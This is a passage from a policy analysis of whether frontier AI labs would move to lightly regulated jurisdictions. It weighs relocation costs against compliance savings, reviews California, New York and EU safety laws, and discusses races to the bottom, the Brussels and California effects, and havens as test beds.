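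| Activity | Easy to move? | Was the rule costly? | Main markets still open? | Reliable institutions in the haven? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting factories | Often not | Usually not | Yes, through exports | Varied |
| Bank lending | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes, where light rules worked best |
| Profits in tax havens | Yes, on paper | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Uber's tests | Yes | Little money, but unwelcome disclosure | Yes | Sound courts, weak oversight |
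| HavenCo's servers | Yes | For a few customers | Only partly | No |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges | Yes | Yes, sometimes a ban | Until American enforcement | Mixed |
| Stem-cell research | Only for some people | Yes, lost funding | Yes, through publication | Yes, in Britain |

To escape regulation, a company must be able to move the regulated activity, but not the whole company. In these cases, equipment and legal registration moved quickly. Uber's 16 cars were easier to move than its engineers, and most of the stem-cell scientists stayed.

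Before it moves, a company must also find moving easier than any way of living with the rule. Moving is rarely the only alternative to obeying, as the Americans who replaced federal money with private money showed. The burden of a rule includes delay, disclosure and embarrassment as well as money. Uber went to Arizona over a permit that had only a small fee, and changed its mind within months.

A haven needs reliable institutions of its own to attract companies, especially those that would invest heavily or have no other reason to be there. Evidence from banks and tax havens consistently supports this, while evidence from factories is mixed. The most attractive haven may still be one that protects property well but supervises safety badly, because institutions can be reliable without being strict.

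Finally, the company has to be able to keep selling in its main markets. The pollution studies concern rules about how companies make things, which apply only inside the country that sets them. A Mexican factory could sell steel in the United States without obeying American rules on smoke. Binance, however, faced rules about whom it served, and those still applied when it moved from one country to another.

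## Would frontier AI labs move to a haven?

Frontier labs already use data centres in several countries, but they have kept their headquarters and most of their researchers where they were. Complying with today's safety rules probably costs them far less than a full move would. A law that stopped them from training better models would give them a much stronger reason to leave, although their home governments might then try to prevent the move.

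### Legal domicile

A lab could change its legal domicile more easily than anything else, but it would gain little from doing so because the main safety rules depend on what a lab develops and where it sells. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If it registered in Buenos Aires and changed nothing else, it would have much the same duties as before.

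Re-registering would also be awkward. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. A trust can elect most of its directors, and the company's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Lawyers would have to recreate this structure under foreign law. American tax law also discourages such moves. If the old shareholders still own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the United States generally continues to tax it as an American company.

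### Research staff

AI companies cluster in a few cities. Of the 500 most valuable, 70 are in San Francisco, 44 in New York, 23 in Beijing and 19 in London, according to Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*. Another 52 are in the Bay Area cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara. In April 2026 the research jobs on Anthropic's *Join our team* page were mostly in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, with some fellowships in London and Ontario.

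Labs open research offices abroad, but they choose cities that already have researchers. Bowden (2026), in *OpenAI to Establish Its Largest International Research Hub in London*, reported that OpenAI would expand its team of 30 researchers in London. Anthropic has taken offices there for 800 people, about four times its staff in the city, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London*.

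London has Google DeepMind, several leading universities and many other AI employers. Britain's lack of a law on frontier models may add to London's appeal, but most countries have no such law, and few of them have attracted a large research office.

Changes in the supply of researchers could eventually help other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks the United States first for AI talent but finds that the number of AI specialists moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Digital Science, a data company, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* adds that nearly 70% of researchers who took their first degree in China were still there in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. The two rankings evidently define talent differently, but on either count the researchers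 are in large countries with big universities, and a small haven would have to persuade them to leave.

### Training and serving compute

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. Epoch AI is a research group that follows the industry through customs records, satellite images and building permits.

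The five largest AI data centres on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States. The biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can supply its chips with 1,246 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are also in the United States. In September these lists covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and they are more likely to miss small sites than large ones.

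Most frontier labs rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A lab that rents can't move its current chips to a haven, but it can rent its next ones somewhere else.

Long contracts limit that freedom. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion of agreements between Anthropic and suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay for 70% of this, or $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity, though a supplier might agree to provide some of it abroad.

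Even so, companies do build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's list includes two sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though companies may never finish some of them. American companies are involved in many foreign projects, including those that governments describe as national. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks more than 170 of these national projects. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

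Compute for serving models is easier to spread across countries than compute for training them. A lab can run copies of a finished model in many places, but to train one it needs a very large number of chips working closely together, and it has to protect the unfinished model from theft. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, but the chart assigns each model to its developer's country, so it doesn't show where the training took place.

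### Why speed matters more than tax

When companies choose a site for a data centre, they care most about how soon they can switch it on. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, built a financial model of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years and compared ten countries. In the United States such a data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion. They estimated how much of that its owner would lose if conditions worsened:

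| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| The data centre opens a year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs apply to servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a data centre of this size could earn nearly $200 million a month at current prices. Chips make up most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour don't save much.

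A project takes about 22 months to go from approval to its first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out early planning and the effects of this year's war between the United States and Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first and the United States second. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A long war in the Gulf could push the UAE down to sixth.

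The model relies mostly on public data, and its authors trust the general pattern more than any single figure. It suggests that a country could attract data centres by building quickly, without lifting any safety rule, and that a country with no AI law and a slow electricity grid would struggle to attract them.

### Customers

Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each pay it more than $100,000 a year, according to Tully. If the company stopped selling in Europe, it would escape European rules but lose its European revenue.

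A lab that moved could lose some customers even if every market stayed open to it. A bank or government department that shares confidential data with its AI supplier may want that supplier to be under a legal system it knows. It would also find the supplier harder to defend to its auditors if the haven had a reputation for loose oversight.

### What the main safety rules require

The laws that a frontier lab might want to escape are mostly about testing, planning and disclosure:

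- **California's SB 53** applies its main duties to developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar duties but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
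- **The EU's AI Act** requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They must also document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these laws requires an official to approve a model before its release. Labs also have little federal law to escape. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

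Labs don't publish their compliance costs, so any figure is a guess. Suppose a lab needs 100 specialists at $1 million each a year and spends another $100 million a year on outside testing and legal work, for a total of $200 million. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The assumed compliance bill would be 0.5% of that. It would be about 0.6% of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, which were $34 billion according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

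By comparison, the average American industry in Levinson and Taylor's study spent 1.22% of its value added on pollution control, and most factories stayed. The true saving from a move would probably be less than $200 million, because labs already test their models for their own reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety plans before California required them to.

### A worked comparison

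This example uses a hypothetical lab, about the size of Anthropic, that is considering moving its research and its next large data centre to a haven. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the hypothetical lab earns about $67 billion a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs $178 million per 100 megawatts. Tully's figures suggest that Anthropic has about half its revenue left after paying for compute. The other numbers in the example are assumptions.

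| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance avoided | The whole $200 million disappears | $0.2 billion saved every year |
| Delay | One gigawatt of new compute opens three months late | $1.8 billion lost once |
| Staff | Of 1,000 researchers, 800 move at $250,000 each, and 200 resign and cost $2 million each to replace | $0.6 billion lost once |
| Sales | Customers take away 2% of one year's business, half of which would have been left after compute costs | $0.7 billion lost once |

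The move would cost $3.1 billion and save $200 million a year, so it would take more than 15 years to pay for itself. To recover the cost in five years, the lab would have to save about $620 million a year, roughly three times the assumed amount.

The assumptions overstate the benefit of moving. A lab that still sold in California, New York and Europe would have to follow most of the rules there, so it would lose much of the saving. But $620 million is only about 1.5% of the lab's yearly spending on compute, so a law would not have to be extreme to cost that much.

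A rule that delayed new models could make moving worthwhile. Suppose the lab releases two models a year and each raises revenue by 10%. If officials held each model back for a month, the lab would lose about $1.1 billion in sales a year, or $560 million after compute costs. Adding the $200 million for compliance would bring the yearly cost to $760 million, and the move would pay for itself in about four years. But a government that required approval would probably require it for every model sold in the country, wherever the developer was based.

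The result also depends on how fast the haven can build. If the data centre opened there three months sooner than it could at home, the $1.8 billion loss would become a gain of about the same size, equal to what the lab would save on compliance over nine years. The lab would then want to build there whatever the safety rules were. It could leave its researchers in San Francisco, which is roughly what labs do when they rent data centres abroad.

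### If the rule were a pause

A pause on training more capable models would be a different kind of cost, because the lab could still sell its existing models but investors value it mainly for future ones. Before Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, people expected the company to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Tully. If a one-year pause reduced the lower figure by 10%, shareholders would lose $180 billion. Moving would cost far less, even at ten times the amount in the table.

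Labs would be most tempted to move if the pause applied in only one country, because a lab that left could keep improving its models while those that stayed could not. A cap on model size would also tempt labs to move, but only those close to the cap.

The calculation changes again if the lab loses its customers. A government that thought a model too dangerous to train at home would have little reason to welcome the same model from abroad. If the lab permanently lost half its sales, it would presumably lose much more than a tenth of its value. So a lab facing a pause would have to judge whether it could keep its markets, chip supply and staff after leaving, and the saving on compliance would hardly matter.

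A lab's home government might also try to stop it from moving. In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export-control law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI. The government could use the same law against a lab that tried to take its models out of the country.

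### What labs have threatened and what they have asked for

Companies have sometimes warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened several offices in the EU, and in 2025 it signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act.

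Altman threatened to leave a market, not to move to a haven. Such a threat can influence legislators while a law is still a draft, but it is expensive to carry out, and OpenAI did not do so.

OpenAI made a softer argument about copyright in its 2025 response to a British government consultation. It asked for a broad exemption that would let companies train models on protected works, and presented this as a chance for Britain to become Europe's AI capital. Britain had not granted the exemption when OpenAI chose London for its largest research office outside the United States. The company evidently wanted London's researchers enough to come anyway. It could also train its models in another country, so the decision doesn't show that copyright law was unimportant to it.

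The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that companies and politicians use the fear of losing an AI race to resist regulation, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The second claim is too general, since stronger environmental rules pushed some factories and investment abroad, and banks expanded in countries with lighter supervision. But Abiri may be right about frontier labs, because the markets with the most rules are also among the richest.

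Some labs have supported the laws that bind them. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before it passed, although it would have preferred a federal law. In its own proposal for a transparency law, Anthropic asked for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that apply only to the largest developers.

In September 2026 the labs' leaders went much further. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would accept financial losses for safety (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

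Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made this charge and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Trump called the leaders' concerns a hoax. The labs' defenders can point out that Amodei also invited outside evaluators to work permanently in Anthropic's offices, a step the company could take alone.

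A lab's motive for supporting limits hardly affects whether it would flee them. A lab that sincerely wants limits has no reason to leave, and neither does one that expects them to hurt its rivals more. But both would want the limits to apply to everyone. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unilaterally. If the United States imposed a pause and other countries didn't, shareholders could press even lab leaders who had supported limits to leave the country.

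Labs have also complained about unpredictable rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the government blocked Anthropic's models and took charge of an OpenAI launch, AI executives told Politico that such improvised decisions did more damage than anything President Biden had proposed. They wanted formal rules instead. A haven could appeal to them if it offered stable law, but less so if it offered only a president's promise not to regulate, which would be another improvised decision.

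A lab may also stay and comply only in part. Kahn reports that in September a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its Astra models. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI avoided some of the law's requirements without the expense of moving.

### The response to Argentina

Milei's promise not to regulate AI has drawn many visitors. He and his aides met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to logs obtained by the Associated Press and reported by ABC News. Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's largest site in Texas, sought talks with Argentine energy officials about investments backed by the American government.

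Firm commitments are harder to find. Green Capital, a Polish renewable-energy company, plans to build a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia and rent it to technology companies, but it had no customer as of November. Pampa Energía, an Argentine power company, has offered large amounts of gas-fired electricity for another data centre but is still looking for a developer. In October 2025 OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a Patagonian project that could cost up to $25 billion, but the letter does not oblige them to build it.

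Some of this delay is normal, because large data centres take years to build and the tax cut for them has not yet passed. But the plans are all for data centres, and their backers talk mostly about power and space. None of the labs has announced that it will move its headquarters or main research to Argentina. The country trails its neighbours as a place for data centres, although Milei's promise is bolder than theirs.

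### Manus and the reach of a home state

In summer 2025 the AI company Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, taking some of its engineers and dismissing most of its remaining Chinese staff. Chinese entrepreneurs had founded the company, and it had become famous that March for an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as research and travel planning. In December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

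China had not stopped the move, but it objected to the sale. In January 2026 its commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

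Manus is an imperfect comparison for a frontier lab. It built its product largely on other companies' models, and it seems to have left China to reach American investors and customers rather than to avoid a safety rule. China also has powers over its citizens that an American president would struggle to use. Still, the Chinese government treated a small start-up as a national asset even after it had registered elsewhere. The United States would have more at stake if OpenAI or Anthropic tried to leave, since Trump describes AI as a contest with China that his country must win.

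### The case for leaving

Some people will find this picture too static. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and since mid-2024 the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest data centre would have about five times as much capacity in two years. Today's sites will soon be small by comparison, so labs will make many of their most important location decisions in the next few years.

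AI labs may find it harder to choose the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints there. In November 2026, voters opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. If delays grew by a year, several other countries would offer better returns than the United States.

A halt is no longer a remote threat either. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. In November several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most powerful models. A cautious lab might prepare for such a ruling by putting some training compute abroad, even if it hoped never to need it. It could present this as ordinary expansion, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

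New companies would find it easier to choose a haven than established ones, because a start-up has no long contracts, no staff to uproot and few customers to lose. Polluting industries similarly responded to strict rules mainly by opening fewer new plants. But recent founders have preferred places with plenty of researchers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, opened Safe Superintelligence in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv in 2024. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for his new company, AMI Labs, although the AI Act applies there. A newcomer would also need enormous sums to catch up. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and now spends about that much every four days.

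Labs could come to need fewer researchers. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI. If this works, a lab may need fewer people in San Francisco and more chips wherever it can power them, which would weaken its strongest tie to its present home. But people would still own and direct the lab, and a government could pressure them much as China pressured the founders of Manus.

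## Do havens weaken safety rules elsewhere?

A haven could weaken safety rules in other countries even if no frontier lab moved there. A government may drop a planned rule for fear that companies will leave, or copy the haven's lighter rule to compete. If AI work does move, the rules at home cover less of it. But an accident in a haven can instead persuade other governments to become stricter. Labs have little reason to move today, so governments weakening their own rules matters more for now than labs leaving.

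### How a race to the bottom works

In a race to the bottom, governments repeatedly cut a standard that they would all prefer to keep. For example, two equal countries, A and B, might each earn $10 billion a year from AI companies under the same strict safety rule. If either country alone switched to a light rule, it would draw $6 billion of business from the other, but the light rule would also cause accidents that cost it $4 billion a year.

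If A switches alone, it has $16 billion of business and $4 billion of accidents, leaving $12 billion, while B is left with $4 billion. B can raise its total to $6 billion by switching too, because the business it regains is worth more than the accidents it then has. Both countries end up with $6 billion instead of $10 billion, and neither will go back to the strict rule alone, since it would fall to $4 billion.

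More dangerous technology can stop the race if the place that loosens its rule bears all the harm. With accidents costing $8 billion, A would have only $8 billion left after undercutting B, so it would keep the strict rule. But if half the damage falls on B, as it might if people there use models trained in A, then A bears only $4 billion and gains by loosening its rule, while B is left with nothing.

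| Situation | Both strict | One country switches | Both light | Does switching pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents cost $4 billion, all at home | $10 billion each | $12 billion for it, $4 billion for the other | $6 billion each | Yes |
| Accidents cost $8 billion, all at home | $10 billion each | $8 billion for it, $4 billion for the other | $2 billion each | No |
| Accidents cost $8 billion, half of it abroad | $10 billion each | $12 billion for it, nothing for the other | $2 billion each | Yes |
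| Accidents cost $4 billion, but the large market keeps its rule | $10 billion each | $7 billion for it, $9 billion for the other | Does not arise | No |

In the last row, B is a market every lab needs, and it applies its rule to every model sold there. A lab gains little by moving to A, so only $1 billion of business moves. If most labs kept following B's rule, A would have fewer accidents than the table assumes and might gain slightly by switching. But B would still have $9 billion, more than the $6 billion it would get by copying A, so the race would stop there.

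Real governments also respond to each other over time. If B copied A after a year, A would gain $2 billion in the first year and lose $4 billion every year after that. Two countries with large AI industries therefore have good reason to hold back. This reason doesn't apply to a small country with no AI industry, because it has no AI business for others to take.

### Evidence from taxes and labour rules

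Countries have competed over corporate tax for decades, so economists can measure how strongly they react to each other. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries cut their headline rates by an average of one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. The reaction appeared only among countries that let capital move freely, as one would expect if governments feared losing investment.

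The average corporate tax rate in rich countries fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to less than 25% today. Revenue from the tax held up as a share of national income, partly because governments also abolished deductions. Competition between countries therefore cut the rate by about half at most, and it did not eliminate the tax.

Labour standards show a similar pattern. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) examined 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

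Milberg and Amengual reviewed the evidence on zones for the International Labour Organization in 2008 and found that wages were often higher inside zones than outside, but that zone workers had more trouble forming unions. Bangladesh barred unions from its export zones while allowing them in the rest of the country. It never extended the ban beyond the zones, and in 2004, under threat of losing American trade privileges, it let zone workers form associations. A lighter rule can therefore last for decades in a zone without spreading, and a large customer can get it changed.

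AI safety rules could weaken in the same way as labour standards, with the law unchanged but agencies understaffed and inspectors lenient. The tax estimates are good evidence that governments react to each other, but we can't infer from them how far AI rules would weaken, because those rules cost labs so little.

### Laws that governments held back

Governments rarely admit to abandoning a rule because they fear companies will leave. One of the best-documented cases is California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that it covered any company doing business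 in the state, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to the veto, but nobody can separate its effect from that of his other reasons.

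Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but the country still has no such law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that the government may have feared losing investment, especially from American companies that can easily go elsewhere. The paper also argues that Britain's market is small enough for a company to abandon. It therefore recommends requirements close to labs' existing practices and to EU rules, which would give labs little reason to leave.

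The same fear had less effect on the EU's AI Act. In June 2023, more than 150 European executives warned that the draft would push innovative companies abroad. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The final law kept binding duties, though it reserved the strictest ones for the most capable models.

Abiri argues that governments give in to such fears too easily. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The belief assumes that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that safety rules seriously slow developers down, and that being ahead makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions, noting against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.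 He warns that if every country acts on the belief, the result is "mutually assured deregulation", in which all of them are less safe.

The shrinking gap suggests that a country gains little lasting advantage from deregulating, but also that a country that slowed down could lose its lead within months. Abiri's case is therefore strongest for rules that cause little delay, such as today's disclosure laws, and weaker for a pause.

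Abiri also sees this fear in China, where the government in 2023 dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services before launch, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. He concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from its public statements. China was also worried about falling behind a rival, and that worry can weaken a rule even if no company threatens to leave.

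Warnings about foreign competition don't always persuade lawmakers to weaken rules. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

### Why strict rules sometimes spread

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom in *Trading Up* (1995), and called it the California effect. California limited car exhaust more strictly than the rest of the United States, and carmakers couldn't afford to give up its market. Building every car to California's limits was often cheaper than making two versions. Companies that had paid to comply also had reason to want the same rule for their competitors. Other states adopted California's limits, and national standards moved towards them.

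Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the EU's similar influence on world markets the "Brussels effect". It can be de facto, when companies choose to follow EU rules in other countries, or de jure, when other governments adopt similar laws. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains how the de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. A Guatemalan company that must meet EU rules to export would probably lobby for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors face them too.

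Neither effect proves that the rule is good. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford for treating companies' compliance as evidence that European values deserve to spread, when companies may comply only because they want access to the market.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft AI Act. They expected a de facto effect where five conditions held:

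- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries'.
- Its regulators are competent enough to write and enforce workable rules.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance raises the price or limits the product.
- Maintaining a separate version for other countries is expensive.

The last condition is the most disputed for frontier models. Suppose a lab would spend $50 million a year to maintain a less restricted model outside Europe, and would lose $20 million a year in sales by offering everyone the European version. It would sell the European version everywhere. If the less restricted model cost only $5 million a year to maintain, the lab would keep both versions.

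*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides of this dispute. One side argues that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and give the full safety documents only to European customers. Privacy law, by contrast, forced companies to rebuild the systems that stored their data. The other side argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would be expensive.

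Each argument seems right about some duties. A lab that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons will probably keep that training everywhere, but it can easily send incident reports only to Brussels. A company can also withhold a product from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that could process images. European rules then have less influence on what the company sells elsewhere.

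### The EU's delay and the two effects

In June 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, had been due to apply from August 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 where the AI is part of another product. The law that delayed these rules also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent.

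American influence may have contributed to the delay. European leaders who feared falling behind a deregulating United States called for a pause, and CEPA, a think tank in Washington, asked whether Europe was experiencing a "Washington effect". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that American lobbying influenced the EU's priorities in applying the Act. But Europe also had its own reasons for the delay. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wanted to pause the high-risk rules to help European companies compete. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* supported him, noting that American companies had produced 40 large models in a year and European companies three. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

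Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a Washington effect, meaning the spread of strict American rules, was unlikely. They gave less attention to the chance that a large country with light rules would lead others to weaken theirs. If that happened in Europe, the pressure came from the world's largest AI industry, and a small haven could not exert as much.

The delay did not cover the duties on frontier labs. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Euronews 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). It could then evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission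 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A de facto Brussels effect on frontier models is therefore still possible, though four months of enforcement is too short a time to show one. Much depends on the EU's capacity to enforce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

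The de jure effect has been weak, even before the delay. Anda Bologa of CEPA found few imitators. Similar bills in Canada and Brazil had stalled, and South Korea had passed a much lighter law. Schwab and colleagues later compared 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier lab of their own. Sixteen addressed at least three of the study's four subjects, such as testing and incident reports, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. No other jurisdiction had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. South Korea may be the only one outside the EU that requires developers to test their models, but the study is inconsistent about whether Korean law does.

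Even similar rules can cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds would face the EU's strictest duties but no equivalent ones in South Korea.

These weak rules don't prove a race to the bottom. Most of the 20 never had a strict rule to relax, and some use financial supervisors or government purchasing instead of a general AI law. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted binding testing requirements, but none has passed them.

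The California effect has done better. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, two months before the Commission proposed the European delay. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which its governor had changed to resemble California's law more closely. Congress has not passed a similar national law. New York is only one state, but it followed California while the federal government was arguing for lighter rules.

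### Havens as test beds

Defenders of havens argue that other countries can learn from them, by seeing how many accidents happen under light rules before deciding whether to relax their own. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for such experiments in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". China used its early zones in much this way, and extended some of their market reforms to other cities.

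Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, takes a similar view of regulation in general. He thinks the AI Act's influence abroad is better understood as regulators learning from one experiment among several than as everyone else copying a standard. On that view, it is useful for countries to regulate differently as long as they share their results.

For this to work, an AI haven would have to publish which models companies developed there, which safety measures they skipped, what their tests found, and which accidents occurred. It would also have to report near misses, because a few years without a disaster prove little. If five labs work in a haven for four years, and each has a 5% chance of a disaster every year, there is still a 36% chance that no disaster occurs. Another government that saw only the clean record could easily conclude that the light rules were safe.

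None of the 20 jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues has a binding duty to report near misses. The EU's code of practice covers them, but lets the developer judge which are serious enough to matter. None of the jurisdictions has a body that combines reports from different companies either, so the same fault could appear in several models without anyone noticing the pattern. A haven would therefore have to disclose more than most countries with stricter rules do, even though its main attraction, like Arizona's for Uber, is that it requires less of companies.

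Regulatory sandboxes are better designed for learning. Under the AI Act, a company leaves a sandbox with a report on what it did and what the authorities learned. Ahern (2025) reports in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that Spain plans to publish guides and a best-practice report from its first group of companies. But she expects confidentiality worries to deter some companies, and warns that companies may shop around for the most convenient country. She also found little research on whether sandboxes work. Some studies link financial sandboxes to more venture capital, but that isn't evidence that the products became safer.

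### Would an accident stay local?

Brandeis's argument also requires the harm to stay within the jurisdiction running the experiment. For some uses of AI, it largely would. If a haven allowed an AI system to prescribe medicines in its hospitals, the patients there would bear most of the risk, and other countries could study the results before deciding whether to allow it too.

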